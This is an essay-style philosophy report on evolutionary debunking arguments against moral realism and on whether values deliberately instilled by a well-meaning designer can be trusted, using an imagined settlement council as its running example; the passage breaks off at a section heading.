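# Can Values Instilled on Purpose Be Trusted if Their Designer Meant Well?

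## Why the origin of a value can be a reason to doubt it

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are about and whether anyone can know them to be true. It overlaps with the theory of knowledge, which studies what makes a belief justified, or reasonable to hold. A question in both fields is whether people should trust their values less after learning where those values came from. People do not begin life by choosing what to care about. Most of it comes from biology, parents, schools and religions, and sometimes a person or group sets out to give others particular values. In this report, a designer is anyone who does this, whether a god, a founder, an educator or a company. An instilled value is a value, or a belief about what is valuable, that someone deliberately caused others to have.

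People who discover that their values were instilled naturally worry about whether they can trust those values. Philosophers have examined in detail the similar worry that natural selection shaped human morality for reasons unrelated to moral truth.

### The parts of a debunking argument

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses its justification because of how people came to hold it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person believes a claim. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the person's belief is unjustified. Kahane's simplest example is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Nothing connects the coin to the facts, so someone who notices they formed a belief this way cannot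 reasonably keep it.

To satisfy the causal premise, a debunking argument has to show that an off-track process explains so much of a belief that it leaves no room for a process that does track the truth. Finding a cause that has no bearing on whether the belief is true is not enough, since many beliefs have such causes. Kahane remarks that with more musical talent, Einstein might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this does not count against the theory. In *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, Schechter describes being bored, going online, reading an article about the red-spotted newt and forming several new beliefs about newts. Although boredom helped cause those beliefs, the article was a guide to the facts about newts.

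The reasons people give for a belief matter as well as its origin. Some writers have traced Karl Marx's views on alienation to a painful skin disease. Even if they are right, a critic still has to answer Marx's arguments for those views. Origins matter most when people have no further arguments to give, and with values they soon reach that point. Most people, asked why pain is bad, can say little more than that it plainly is. If that impression came from a process that does not track the truth, the belief may have no other support.

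People can sometimes tell that a source is unreliable because they already know the truth. They know the colours of things, for example, so they know that tinted glasses distort colour. But Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, points out that this knowledge is not always necessary. Suppose a man announces that the oceans contain exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish, and you find out that he took the figure from the United States trade deficit for 2011. You can dismiss his belief without knowing the right number, because trade deficits have no discernible connection with fish. Debunkers of morality argue in this second way, and they have to, because anyone who could already tell true moral beliefs from false ones could correct for whatever evolution had distorted.

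If a debunking argument succeeds, the belief it targets is unjustified but may still be true. Such an argument relies on what philosophers call a defeater, which is information that takes away a person's justification for a belief, often without showing that the belief is false. *Debunking arguments* (Korman, 2019) gives an example in which you believe a book about events on a distant planet, then learn that its author wrote it as fiction and had no access to any such planet. You should stop believing what you read, but you have learned nothing about the planet, and the book could be accurate by chance. Your belief may also have been justified until you learned how the book was written.

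Showing that a belief is unjustified does not show that it is false. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a handout for a metaethics lecture, illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Richard Joyce. John is neurotically paranoid about Sally. He judges that she is out to get him, and would judge so whatever she did, so his judgement has no support. To conclude that it is probably false, one needs separate grounds for thinking that Sally is unlikely to be plotting against him. Similarly, if people with instilled values lost their justification for thinking that loyalty is good, that would not give them any for thinking it bad.

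A debunking argument also differs from the general doubt that anyone might be wrong about anything. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, holds that a debunker must produce evidence of probable error, as an optometrist does when reporting that your test results suggest blue-green colour blindness. A sceptic who has run no tests warns only that all your senses might be deceiving you. Most people dismiss that warning, but nobody should reject the optometrist's finding just because a wall looks green to them.

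### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The best-known argument of this kind, from Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), is directed against realism. Moral realism is the view that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. A realist about cruelty holds that it would still be wrong if everybody came to approve of it. Realists can accept that attitudes sometimes matter. Schechter notes that his friends detest strawberry ice cream, which is part of why it would be better to bring vanilla to their party. But realists deny that the most basic moral truths depend on anybody's attitudes. Street's target is wider than morality and includes every kind of value, even the value of one's own survival, but the reasoning is the same.

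Street's causal premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. A creature that treated danger to its life as a reason to go ahead would run off cliffs, and its tendencies would disappear with it. The values people share across cultures are largely what this history would lead us to expect. People think that they should stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Street thinks selection shaped cruder motivational tendencies, like those found in chimpanzees, and that reflective judgements were built on these later rather than inherited ready-made. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males kill cubs that are not their own, human morality would have been very different.

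Street presents the evolutionary story as a reasonable speculation and asks what would follow if it were roughly right. Some philosophers dispute that story. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* raises the objection that if people sometimes hold a moral belief because they have recognised a moral fact, then selection and culture alone don't fully explain their moral beliefs.

A realist who accepts the premise has to explain how the pressures of selection relate to the independent moral truths. Street thinks both available answers are bad, so her argument is a dilemma.

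If the realist answers that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to moral truth, then relying on evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck, and given the vast number of values that creatures could have had, it would take a great deal of luck for most human values to be correct. Street argues that moral reflection doesn't solve this problem, even though people have spent thousands of years thinking about how to live and have changed their minds. Reflection always tests some values against others, so if all the original values were distorted, the values people used to correct them were distorted too.

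Suppose instead that selection and moral truth are related. The obvious explanation is that ancestors who could grasp what they had reason to do fared better than those who could not, so selection favoured the ability to recognise moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, which she calls the adaptive link account. On that account, moral judgements spread because they prompted useful responses to circumstances, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. An ancestor who believed in returning favours returned them, and so gained the benefits of cooperation, whether or not the belief was true.

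Street finds the adaptive link account better than the tracking account on every count. It is simpler because it does not need moral truths. It is clearer because the tracking account leaves obscure why noticing an independent moral truth would help an animal survive, as noticing a predator plainly does. It also explains more. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which the adaptive link account can explain because favouring one's group meant favouring relatives and those likely to reciprocate. Many people now think this tendency is a mistake, so a realist who relies on tracking can hardly say that it evolved because it was correct.

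Street concludes that neither of her two options works for realists, and that values must in some way depend on the attitudes of those who have them. The philosophers David Enoch and David Copp reply that natural selection and moral truth could be connected in a way that neither option covers.

### Joyce's belief pill

Joyce starts from similar premises but concludes that people have no grounds one way or the other for their moral beliefs. He supports this with a thought experiment that Sinclair discusses at length in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. One pill makes people believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he lost. You have always believed that he lost, but then you discover that someone once slipped you the "lost" pill. Joyce says that this discovery puts your belief "on the dubious list" without showing it to be false. Napoleon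 did lose, so the example illustrates how a true belief can still be unjustified.

Moral beliefs may be open to doubt even if evolution gave people a capacity for moral thought and did not dictate each belief. Joyce imagines a second pill that makes you form beliefs about Napoleon but leaves chance features of your surroundings to determine which ones. Those beliefs seem no more trustworthy than a belief implanted directly. This pill is also closer to how people instil values in practice, since an upbringing usually passes on a general outlook and circumstances fill in the detail.

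It is harder than it first appears to say why the origin of a belief casts doubt on it in these cases. The reason cannot simply be that the belief can be explained without mentioning its truth. Sinclair observes that his belief that the sun will rise tomorrow is justified, although tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in explaining it. In his moral example, he judges that Jones's act of torture is wrong, partly because it causes unwanted agony. If the agony is what makes the act wrong, then his judgement responds to the relevant fact, even if a full account of how he reached it never uses the word "wrong". Joyce later made a more modest claim. According to the PhilPeople abstract of a 2016 chapter, the evolutionary explanation places a burden of proof on anyone who thinks that some moral beliefs are justified, who must then give a believable account of how moral facts could explain those beliefs.

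### When the source is a designer

Little in these arguments depends on evolution in particular. Vavova says that a debunker could replace the evolutionary premise with another claim about where beliefs came from. Schechter goes further, holding that realists already had to explain how people could be reliable about independent moral truths at all, and that evolution only makes this problem vivid. But Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, maintains that the strength of the evolutionary arguments does depend on empirical details. When values come from a designer, the details surely matter, because they bear directly on whether the source is off track.

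Natural selection has no aims. Tendencies became common because they led to more surviving offspring, and the case for calling the process off track rests on that fact. A designer has aims and beliefs about what is good, and can foresee the people who will result and change course in time, so a designer's shaping can be far better directed than selection. A teacher who drills multiplication tables into children deliberately causes some of their beliefs, but learning this gives no child a reason to doubt that seven eights are fifty-six. A designer's shaping can also be worse than selection, because the designer may want obedience or applause, and may foresee people's doubts and train those doubts out in advance.

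The pill in Joyce's example, which gives you a belief about Waterloo, already has a designer of sorts, since someone slipped it to you. Joyce doesn't specify that person's motives, but they matter. If a historian who knew how the battle ended gave you the pill so that you would get it right, your belief is connected to the battle through the historian's knowledge. There is no such connection if a prankster picked the pill at random. Learning which version is true would therefore make a real difference to whether you should go on believing, even though the pill and the belief are the same in both.

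You could also check a belief about Waterloo in a library, regardless of who instilled it. Shafer-Landau argues more generally that even a brainwashed belief can be credible if evidence untouched by the brainwashing supports it. It is much less clear what could provide such evidence for values.

Suppose a settlement's founding council decided that its descendants would value cooperation, contentment and deference to the council's own plan. It chose which couples would have children, favouring people who were helpful, even-tempered and inclined to follow the plan, and it wrote the lessons that every child would learn. Long after the council's members have died, their descendants prize these values and sincerely believe they are good. Then they find the council's records, in which the council lists the three values, describes its methods and says it wanted later generations to live good lives.

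These descendants do not have to speculate about prehistory to establish the causal premise, because the archive documents it. A descendant who wonders whether contentment matters so much cannot settle the question by how good it seems, since the council arranged for it to seem good. Comparing contentment with cooperation only tests one instilled value against another, which is the difficulty Street raised about reflection. Any inclination to believe the council may also come from the breeding and the lessons.

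The descendants can reply that the council, unlike wind and tides, was trying to bring about what is good, not to win anyone's approval, and that it had some idea of what is good. People who aim at the good and know something about it tend to pass on values that fit it. So the descendants can argue that they have inherited some of the council's reliability, and that learning where their values came from is no reason to give them up. This is the benevolent-designer reply, which claims that instilled values can be trusted because the shaping was aimed at the good.

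The reply takes its pattern from Enoch's and Copp's answers to Street, but the thought behind it is older. In the eighteenth century Thomas Reid put more confidence in beliefs that people form naturally, before they can reason or take instruction. Kahane comments that such trust would be rational if God had designed human beings, since an all-knowing and perfectly good being would then have implanted their dispositions. The comment relies on God's knowledge as much as on God's goodness, and a council has a good deal less of both. Applied to the settlement, the reply needs all of the following premises:

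1. The council was aiming at the good as such, meaning that it tried to bring about whatever is good, guided by its own view of what that is. Aiming at some specific thing that happens to be good, such as survival, is a different matter.
2. A designer with that aim would give people true beliefs about what is valuable, and would not settle for beliefs that are merely useful.
3. The descendants may take at least some claim about what is good for granted when they answer the doubt. Whether this begs the question is in dispute.
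4. It is enough that the instilled values match the good. Alternatively, if truths about the good must also help to explain why the descendants hold those values, they do.
5. The descendants can find out what the council was really aiming at.
6. They can judge that the aim was a good one from independent evidence, that is, evidence whose force does not depend on the values or faculties in doubt.

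## How Enoch and Copp answer evolutionary debunking

Enoch and Copp argue that natural selection could have pushed people's values towards the moral truth even if recognising that truth helped no one to survive, because the values and the truths are both connected to a third thing. They therefore reject Street's claim that realists must say either that selection has no relation to moral truth or that it gave people an ability to detect it.

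A third-factor reply explains the match between moral beliefs and moral truths by something connected to both, without either causing the other. Two clocks in different houses match in the same way when their owners set them by the same radio signal. Enoch calls his version a pre-established harmony, after Leibniz's theory that God made mind and body to run in step, though Enoch's version does not involve God.

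### What Enoch sets out to explain

Enoch defends a demanding form of moral realism that he calls robust realism. On this view, moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks, are not facts that natural science studies, and do not cause anything. A robust realist therefore cannot say that an act's wrongness caused someone to notice it, as a tomato's redness does.

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), Enoch agrees that realists need to explain how people could have access to moral truths, but says that philosophers disagree about what exactly the challenge is. He settles on a version about a correlation in chapter 7 of his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), which Björnsson and Francén Olinder quote at length in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*. Very often, when people accept a moral judgement, it is true, and when they reject one, it is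 false. Something should explain this, but people's judgements do not make the moral truths true, since realism would then be false, and the truths do not cause the judgements, since they cause nothing. If nobody could explain the correlation, that would be a reason to doubt that it exists.

Before offering his explanation, Enoch makes the task easier in two ways. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), he thinks a missing explanation counts against realism but doesn't refute it. Some facts may have no explanation, and a theory with an unexplained fact can still be more plausible overall than its rivals. He also thinks the correlation between moral beliefs and moral truths is fairly weak, so realists need only a modest explanation for it. No realist believes that people are always right about morality, and most think that judging well takes training and sensitivity.

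### The argument from survival

Biologists often speak as if natural selection had aims, because it produces creatures that look designed to survive and reproduce. Enoch borrows this way of speaking, and by the "aim" of selection he means survival, reproductive success, or whatever else the process tends to bring about. He then claims that survival is at least somewhat good. This is a substantive moral claim, meaning a claim about what is in fact good or bad, right or wrong. If it is true, selection has pushed people's values towards something good, and values shaped this way will be somewhat in line with the truth.

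Take the belief that feeding one's children is good. Enoch's explanation of why people hold it, and of why it is true, goes as follows:

1. Parents who thought that feeding their children was good were more likely to feed them.
2. Children who ate were more likely to survive, and they inherited or learned their parents' outlook, so the outlook spread.
3. The survival of children is at least somewhat good.
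4. Whatever helps to bring about something good is to that extent good itself, as a means.
5. Feeding one's children is therefore good, and people tend to believe that it is.

The first two steps are ordinary biology and assume no moral truths, while steps 3 and 4 are about value rather than anyone's beliefs. Feeding children keeps them alive, which links the two halves because it explains why the belief spread and, given step 3, why it is true. Parents don't detect a moral fact at any step, so Enoch can accept Street's adaptive link account, on which moral judgements spread because they were useful.

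Enoch needs only the premise that survival is usually better than the alternative for creatures like us. He does not claim that survival is the greatest good, good in itself, or good for every creature. It might be good only because it makes other good things possible, and the survival of some thoroughly evil creature might be bad. Whether he may assume even his limited premise, when the debunker has called moral beliefs into question, is a separate dispute.

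### How much reliability the argument delivers

The argument works best for beliefs about what keeps people alive, such as that food, shelter, health and mutual help are good. It works less well for the belief that one's own children matter more than other people's. Selection would favour that belief because it helps one's children to survive, but the goodness of survival does not make it true, since the survival of a stranger's child is good too.

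The word "somewhat" also limits what the argument can show. If a parent raids a neighbour's store in a famine, the raid is good in one respect because it keeps the parent's children alive, but it may still be wrong because the neighbour's children will starve. Enoch's premise gives much stronger support to judgements that something is good in one respect than to verdicts about what to do when good things conflict, which is when people usually need moral guidance.

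The claim that survival is somewhat good is compatible with very different levels of moral accuracy, as some invented figures show. Suppose evolved tendencies lead people to approve of 100 kinds of conduct, 90 of which promote survival. If 72 of those 90 are right all things considered, and so are three of the other ten, people are correct about 75 of the 100. If only 36 of the 90 are right, and the other ten are unchanged, people are correct about 39.

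Enoch relies on reflection as well as selection. People remove inconsistencies from their moral views, draw analogies and try to make the whole more coherent. Street objected that reflection only tests some distorted values against others. If Enoch is right, that objection is much weaker, because reflection would start from beliefs of which a fair number are true. Someone who thinks it bad that her own child is hungry may look for a relevant difference between that child and the neighbour's, and find none. She would then have used a belief that selection favoured to correct another that it also favoured. But if she began with a firmer belief that outsiders count for nothing, consistency could instead lead her to care less about the neighbour's child.

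The descendants in the settlement could try the same argument by pointing out that a cooperative community is more likely to survive. That would give them some support for valuing cooperation. It would support contentment less, since a contented population can overlook a failing harvest, and it would not support deference at all until they knew whether the plan was any good.

### Is the match still a matter of luck?

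Enoch's explanation relies on what selection "aims" at happening to be good. On his view goodness causes nothing, so selection does not favour survival on account of its being good. Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, calls this a happy cosmic coincidence and finds the whole story incredible. He points out that Enoch concedes there is something miraculous about it. In Street's image of a boat drifting to Bermuda, Enoch has explained the landing by saying that the wind was blowing towards Bermuda, but not why it was blowing that way.

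Philosophical Disquisitions reports three answers from Enoch to the objection that his account relies on luck. First, it is not clear that selection could have favoured anything else, since a process that did not favour survival and reproduction would hardly count as natural selection. Second, luck also lies behind other abilities that evolution shaped, including the ability to do mathematics, so morality is no worse off. Third, even if some coincidence remains, there is only one. The realist previously had to explain separately why each moral belief was true, such as those about feeding children and returning favours, but now a single fact about survival accounts for all of them.

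The last answer is the best of the three, because reducing many coincidences to one is a gain, and scientific explanations often make progress that way.

The first is weaker than it looks. Selection may be bound to favour survival and reproduction, but creatures can achieve these in very different ways. If Street's lions formed moral beliefs, selection might lead them to believe that killing other males' cubs is good. A realist who had assumed that reproductive success is good would then have to grant that the killing was good in one respect.

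Björnsson and Francén Olinder have no major objection to the explanation, but they suspect that it is too easy to give. Moral beliefs must have some causes, so anyone allowed to assume that certain things are good can combine that assumption with those causes and claim to have explained why moral beliefs match moral truths. A society of raiders could explain the reliability of its moral beliefs by assuming that raiding is good. Enoch can reply that he assumes little and uses it to explain the reliability of many other beliefs, whereas the raiders assume the belief they want to defend. But this is a difference of degree, and it leaves open whether explaining a correlation is the right task. Korman and Locke object that a third factor does not remove the doubt unless moral truths help explain moral beliefs, or vice versa.

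Jeff Behrends (2013) also criticises Enoch's answer, but he offers a replacement with a similar structure. The original worry was that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolved judgements matched independent truths. Behrends argues that, if realism is correct, it would be remarkable if the two did not match to a significant degree. To support this, a realist needs a link that does not depend on survival happening to be good. One candidate is that survival is a means to almost everything else. Whether people have most reason to seek knowledge, raise families or relieve suffering, they can do little of it if they are dead. Survival would then be worth pursuing on almost any view of what matters, and there would be less luck to explain. But two people who disagree about which ends are worth surviving for could both accept this argument, so it does little to settle that question.

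### Other starting premises

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune proposes pleasure, rather than survival, as the third factor. The argument starts from the claim that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who has it. On this account, people evolved to enjoy what helped them reproduce, because individuals who took pleasure in nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and standing in their group pursued these things harder and left more offspring. People then came to judge that what they enjoyed was good. If pleasure is usually good, those judgements are usually true, because they are about pleasant things.

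On Skarsaune's account, the match between our attitudes and what is good depends less on luck than it does on Enoch's. Had humans evolved to enjoy different things, those things would have been pleasant, and so good for the people enjoying them. Skarsaune treats the goodness of pleasure as an independent truth, not a product of evolution. But evolution settled which things are pleasant, and so produced the value and the matching attitude together. A designer could do the same. If the settlement's council bred and taught people to enjoy deferring to its plan, deferring is to that extent good for them, whatever the council's motives were. It does not follow that the plan deserves deference, or that deferring is good for anyone else.

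Skarsaune admits that the mechanism doesn't cover some evolved tendencies, but replies that these have a weaker hold on people than pleasure and pain do. Christian ethics rejects repaying ill with ill, Nietzsche and some of his followers reject the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject giving outsiders a lower moral status. But hardly anyone can believe that it is fine to starve or have their limbs broken. So evolution's influence may be strongest where it leads towards the truth. Skarsaune grants that this argument is less conclusive than the rest of his case.

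Skarsaune also considers what follows if the premise about pleasure and pain is false. There would then be no reason to take an aspirin for a headache or to prefer surgery with an anaesthetic, and many ordinary beliefs would be mistaken. A realist who says that people would be badly wrong about value if pleasure were not good is therefore right. Skarsaune can answer Street without asserting the premise, because if it is true, evolution has not led people far astray, and if it is false, they were badly wrong about value anyway. This shows that realism does not force anyone into scepticism, but it does not help anyone tell whether the premise is true.

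Street anticipated an answer based on pain and argued that realists cannot use it. On her view, a sensation that nobody minded would not be pain, so the badness of pain depends on an attitude, and realists are supposed to believe in values that depend on no attitudes. Skarsaune replies that Street conflates disliking a sensation, wanting it to stop, and judging it bad. An animal with no concepts can be in pain, so pain cannot require a judgement. Realists such as Derek Parfit and Thomas Nagel hold only that the badness of pain does not depend on anyone's judging it bad, and they accept that it depends on the sufferer's dislike. This seems to be what most realists believe. It also fits the definition of realism in terms of basic truths, because the claim that disliked sensations are bad need not itself depend on anyone's attitudes.

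Kevin Brosnan (2011) starts instead from the premise that promoting well-being is good. Selection favoured people who thought cooperation was good, because cooperating helped them and their relatives. Cooperation also tends to make people's lives go better, so the belief that it is good tends to be true. Skarsaune's premise concerns what is good for the person who feels pleasure, so an argument from it would need a further step to reach duties towards others. Brosnan's premise already covers other people, so it fits moral beliefs better.

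Erik Wielenberg's third factor is the believer's own cognitive faculties. Moral Apologetics' *Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 1)*, written by a critic, summarises his proposal that these faculties produce moral beliefs and that having them also gives people certain moral properties. His main example is rights. A creature must be able to reason and reflect to wonder whether it has rights. If every creature with those abilities has rights, then any creature that believes it has rights is correct. Belief and moral fact match very closely here, but the proposal covers few beliefs. It does not settle what to do when rights conflict, or whether to value contentment.

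Another page from the same site, Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, objects that the luck has only moved elsewhere, since it was an astonishing accident that an unguided universe produced exactly the sort of beings that have rights. That may be so, but the accident explains why any beings with rights exist. Once they exist, they need no further luck to believe correctly that they have rights. The more pressing question for Wielenberg is how anyone knows that having these faculties gives a being rights.

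Enoch's explanation concerns the distant past, while others concern what happens when a person makes a judgement. Killoren (2021), in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*, compares two ways of explaining why eyesight is reliable. One is that animals with good eyesight left more offspring, and the other is a description of how the eye works. Killoren prefers the second kind of explanation for morality. When someone sees a hoodlum set fire to a cat, the cat's pain makes the act wrong and also leads the onlooker to believe it is wrong. The two kinds of explanation are compatible, since evolution may have made people responsive to pain. But the second kind gives more detail about particular cases, which helps in checking whether a given judgement was a response to the right thing.

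### Copp's society-centred theory

Copp defends moral naturalism, the view that moral facts are natural facts that ordinary observation and science can investigate. In *Varieties of Moral Naturalism*, Copp (2012) treats this as an optimistic kind of moral realism because it finds a place for moral truth within nature. His own version is the society-centred theory. Every society needs to sustain its population, maintain enough internal harmony for its members to work together, and live peacefully with its neighbours. Some moral codes would meet these needs better than others if people generally accepted them. According to Copp, a basic moral claim is true when it corresponds to a rule in the code that would serve these needs best.

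On this theory, "torture is wrong" is true if the best code for the society forbids torture. Whether the code forbids it is a question of fact, rather like which diet would keep a population healthy. A whole society can get the answer wrong, so the truth does not depend on what its members think.

Copp applied the theory to Street's dilemma in a 2008 paper, *Darwinian Skepticism about Moral Realism*. Early humans depended on their groups, and those whose moral outlook helped them cooperate tended to do better. Groups with workable codes also held together while others broke up. These pressures favoured beliefs that help a society meet its needs. On his theory, the true moral beliefs belong to the code that would best meet those needs, so the pressures brought people's beliefs nearer to the truth.

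Copp says that moral beliefs can come to approximate the truth without selection favouring them for being true, and he calls this quasi-tracking. Suppose a village keeps whichever recipes leave people feeling well, and nobody there knows anything about vitamins. The villagers will make mistakes, but after some generations their cooking will be fairly nutritious. This is no accident, because feeling well and eating nutritious food are closely connected.

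Enoch needs a moral premise to connect survival with goodness. Copp connects them through a theory of what moral truth is, so if the theory is correct, there is no coincidence left to explain. His theory also gives a clearer account of moral error. Hostility to outsiders may have helped small bands compete with one another, but a society needs peace with its neighbours, so the best moral code would restrain that hostility. Copp can therefore explain why this evolved tendency is mistaken.

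But "approximate" is a loose standard. A code can work well enough to last and still be far from the best one available. Slave-owning societies, for example, lasted for centuries. Copp has to say that a code without slavery would have met their needs better. That is plausible, but it depends on history and economics, and many people think the wrongness of slavery does not. The code that suited a band of foragers may also be a poor guide to what a large modern society needs.

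Under Copp's theory, the settlement's descendants would approach their question by investigating whether a code that prizes cooperation, contentment and deference to the council's plan serves the community's needs better than the alternatives. They could compare harvests, quarrels and relations with other towns under different rules. The theory might vindicate deference if the plan was sound, whether or not the council had meant well.

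### Street's reply to Copp and Locke's objection

Street aimed her dilemma at both robust realists, who think that evaluative facts are irreducible and play no part in causal explanations, and naturalists, who identify evaluative facts with natural facts. But in *Reply to Copp* (2008), she concluded that Copp's view was not realist in the sense she was targeting.

Street's reasoning concerns what people have reason to do. Suppose Copp is right about which code would best meet a society's needs. People could have evolved to be fairly good at recognising such facts, but that leaves open whether anyone has reason to follow the code, regardless of what they care about. A smuggling gang also has needs that some set of rules would serve best, but a member who knows those rules can still wonder whether to keep them. If Copp says that everyone has reason to follow their society's best code whatever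 their attitudes, he has to explain how evolved creatures could know this. He then faces the dilemma again, because social animals would be likely to believe it whether or not it was true. If he does not claim that everyone has such a reason, his moral facts are real but do not by themselves settle how to live, and Street does not dispute them.

Copp would not accept that he has left this out. In *Morality in a Natural World*, he sets out to explain how moral judgements bear on action without giving up realism, and Gampel's review of the same title describes this as the book's main emphasis. So Copp and Street disagree about what it takes for a fact to give someone a reason. The disagreement continues in Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), which discusses a 2025 book in which Timothy Williamson defends naturalist realists against Street. Clarke-Doane argues that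 even if people know many mind-independent moral truths, knowing as a matter of fact what they ought to do does not settle what to do. That is close to Street's complaint about Copp, and if it is sound, it applies to every kind of realism, including Enoch's.

Locke (2014), in *Darwinian Normative Skepticism*, divides replies to Street by their account of what selection favoured. The philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a toy sieve clarifies the division. The sieve holds balls of several sizes, and only the smallest, which are all green, fall through. There is selection *for* small balls, because their size lets them through, but only selection *of* green balls, because their colour makes no difference. Proponents of what Locke calls the minimalist response, including Enoch, hold that there was selection *of* reliable moral dispositions, although their reliability made no difference to their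 spread. Proponents of the naturalist response hold that there was selection *for* reliable dispositions. Locke argues that the minimalist response is unacceptable in principle and that the naturalist one faces a very serious difficulty.

On Copp's view, a moral code is correct because it meets a society's needs. If selection favoured codes because they met those needs, then something very close to truth did affect which codes spread. But natural selection mostly rewards the reproduction of individuals, and what helps an individual to reproduce may harm the society, as cheating and seizing power often do. Where the two diverge, a code's correctness does not help it spread. A naturalist can appeal to competition between groups to narrow the gap, but how far it does so is an empirical question. The naturalist must also explain why moral truth consists in meeting a society's needs rather than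 in some other natural fact, such as the happiness of individuals. The usual evidence for such a choice is intuitions about cases, which evolution has shaped. Copp returned to this problem in a 2019 paper on how to avoid begging the question.

Ip (2020), in *A Defence of the Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, argues that none of the third-factor replies from Copp, Enoch and Wielenberg is acceptable, and that a better one is unlikely to appear. This goes further than the arguments above support, since they show that each reply has a gap but not that the gaps are impossible to fill.

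### If value depends on attitudes

Street herself answers the debunking problem by giving up realism. On her view, what is valuable for a person depends on the evaluative attitudes they already have. A value judgement is true for someone if it would withstand scrutiny in light of their other values and the relevant facts. Because the attitudes that selection shaped determine what is valuable, there is no independent truth that selection could have missed. People can still make mistakes. For example, someone who values her health but believes smoking is harmless is wrong to think she has no reason to stop.

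The same reasoning applies when a designer produced the attitudes. Suppose one council wanted its descendants to live good lives and another wanted only obedience, but both instilled the same values. On Street's view, the same things are valuable for both sets of descendants. Learning its council's motives would not show either group that its values were mistaken, and neither would need the benevolent-designer reply. This is a considerable advantage for anyone who wants to remove the worry about origins.

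The archive could still give the descendants reasons to change. Perhaps they valued deference because they believed wise people who had studied the land wrote the plan, but the records show that the council wrote it in an afternoon. Their own standards would then count against deferring to it. They might also value honesty and resent how the council chose which couples would have children. In each case, though, the criticism has to come from something else they care about.

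A designer can exploit this. A council that foresaw such criticism could remove the attitudes that would support it, by breeding out resentment and teaching children that deference needs no justification. If it succeeded completely, the descendants would have no values that counted against deference, and on Street's view deference would be valuable for them. More thorough control by the designer would leave the descendants less to be mistaken about. Outsiders might be appalled, but they would be judging by their own values.

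Street accepts consequences like this. In later work she grants that an imaginary Caligula who wanted above all to torture people, and whose values were perfectly consistent, would have most reason to torture them. She adds that real people are very unlike him, because nearly everyone has attitudes that conflict with such an aim. This is less reassuring about people made by a designer than about people produced by evolution, since a designer with enough control could set out to make a Caligula. A realist can say that such a person would be badly mistaken about what is good, but must also allow that a designer might have made the rest of us mistaken. The realist therefore has reason to ask what the designer was aiming at.

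## What it means for shaping to be aimed at the good

Enoch's argument requires only a process that tends towards something good. A designer also has intentions, and people who say that a designer aimed at the good may mean different things. Three fathers, for example, might each have a daughter who grows up loving music. The first wants his daughter to live well, whatever that involves, and teaches her to love music because he thinks it belongs in a good life. The second wants a violinist in the family because violinists earn money in his town. Playing is good for his daughter, but he has never thought about that. The third has no settled view about music. He takes his daughter to concerts, workshops and football matches, teaches her to notice what is worth her time, and leaves her to judge.

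The father who wants his daughter to live well is aiming at the good as such. The father who wants her to be a violinist is aiming at a good thing. The father who leaves her to judge for herself is trying to give her the ability to find out what is good. The benevolent-designer reply could appeal to any of these aims, but what has to be true for the reply to succeed depends on which aim it appeals to.

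### Aiming at the good as such

Someone who aims at the good as such is like a traveller looking for the best inn in town. She heads for the inn she believes is best, and changes course if a local persuades her that another is better. Similarly, a council with this aim would have dropped contentment from its lessons if it had come to think contentment a vice. But the traveller relies on her beliefs about the inns, so if her guidebook is out of date, she can end up at a bad one however sincerely she wants the best.

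The council could pass on reliability only if its view of the good was largely correct and its breeding and lessons produced the values it intended, and good intentions don't guarantee either condition.

The council may also have been a better judge of some of its three values than of others. Its members presumably had some experience of cooperation, having seen neighbours cooperate and fail to cooperate. With contentment, they could easily have confused what was good for later generations with what would make those generations easy to lead. To be right about deference, they had to be right both that the plan was good and that people who had no part in writing it would be better off following it than thinking for themselves. If the council was right about seven such questions in ten, and the two judgements were independent, it would be right about both only 49 per cent of the time.

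### Aiming at a good thing

Suppose the archive showed instead that the council cared only about the settlement's survival. The descendants could still borrow Enoch's reasoning and argue that because survival is good, values chosen to serve it are roughly right. The council would not have needed to know anything about the good. But the argument works only if survival is in fact good and the values that serve it are mostly correct.

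Crummett and Swenson, in *God and moral knowledge*, doubt that values which serve survival will mostly be correct. They imagine bees and wolves with moral beliefs, much as Street imagined humans who had evolved like lions. Behaviour that helps a group survive may still be wrong. The settlement, for instance, might be most likely to survive a bad winter if it turned away starving strangers. A council that cared only about survival would then have taught children to do this with a clear conscience.

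A designer can also shape traits to fit a single goal much more thoroughly than selection does. Selection left people with curiosity, a love of music and many other traits that may do little for survival. A council with enough control could remove any trait that got in the way of its goal. A narrow aim can therefore do more damage when the designer has more power, even if the aim is good.

In *From Moral Realism to Axiarchism*, Cutter argues that a designer with an arbitrary purpose, such as making spaghetti, would give us little reason to expect something as valuable as reliable moral beliefs. A designer who acts for the sake of the good would give us a reason to expect them.

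It can be hard for an observer to tell whether a council was aiming at survival or at the good as such. A council that promoted survival because it believed survival mattered most was aiming at the good, with a narrow view of it. But if the council had learned that survival deprived its descendants of everything that made their lives worth living, it would have reconsidered only if it cared about survival for the sake of the good.

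### Giving people the ability to find out

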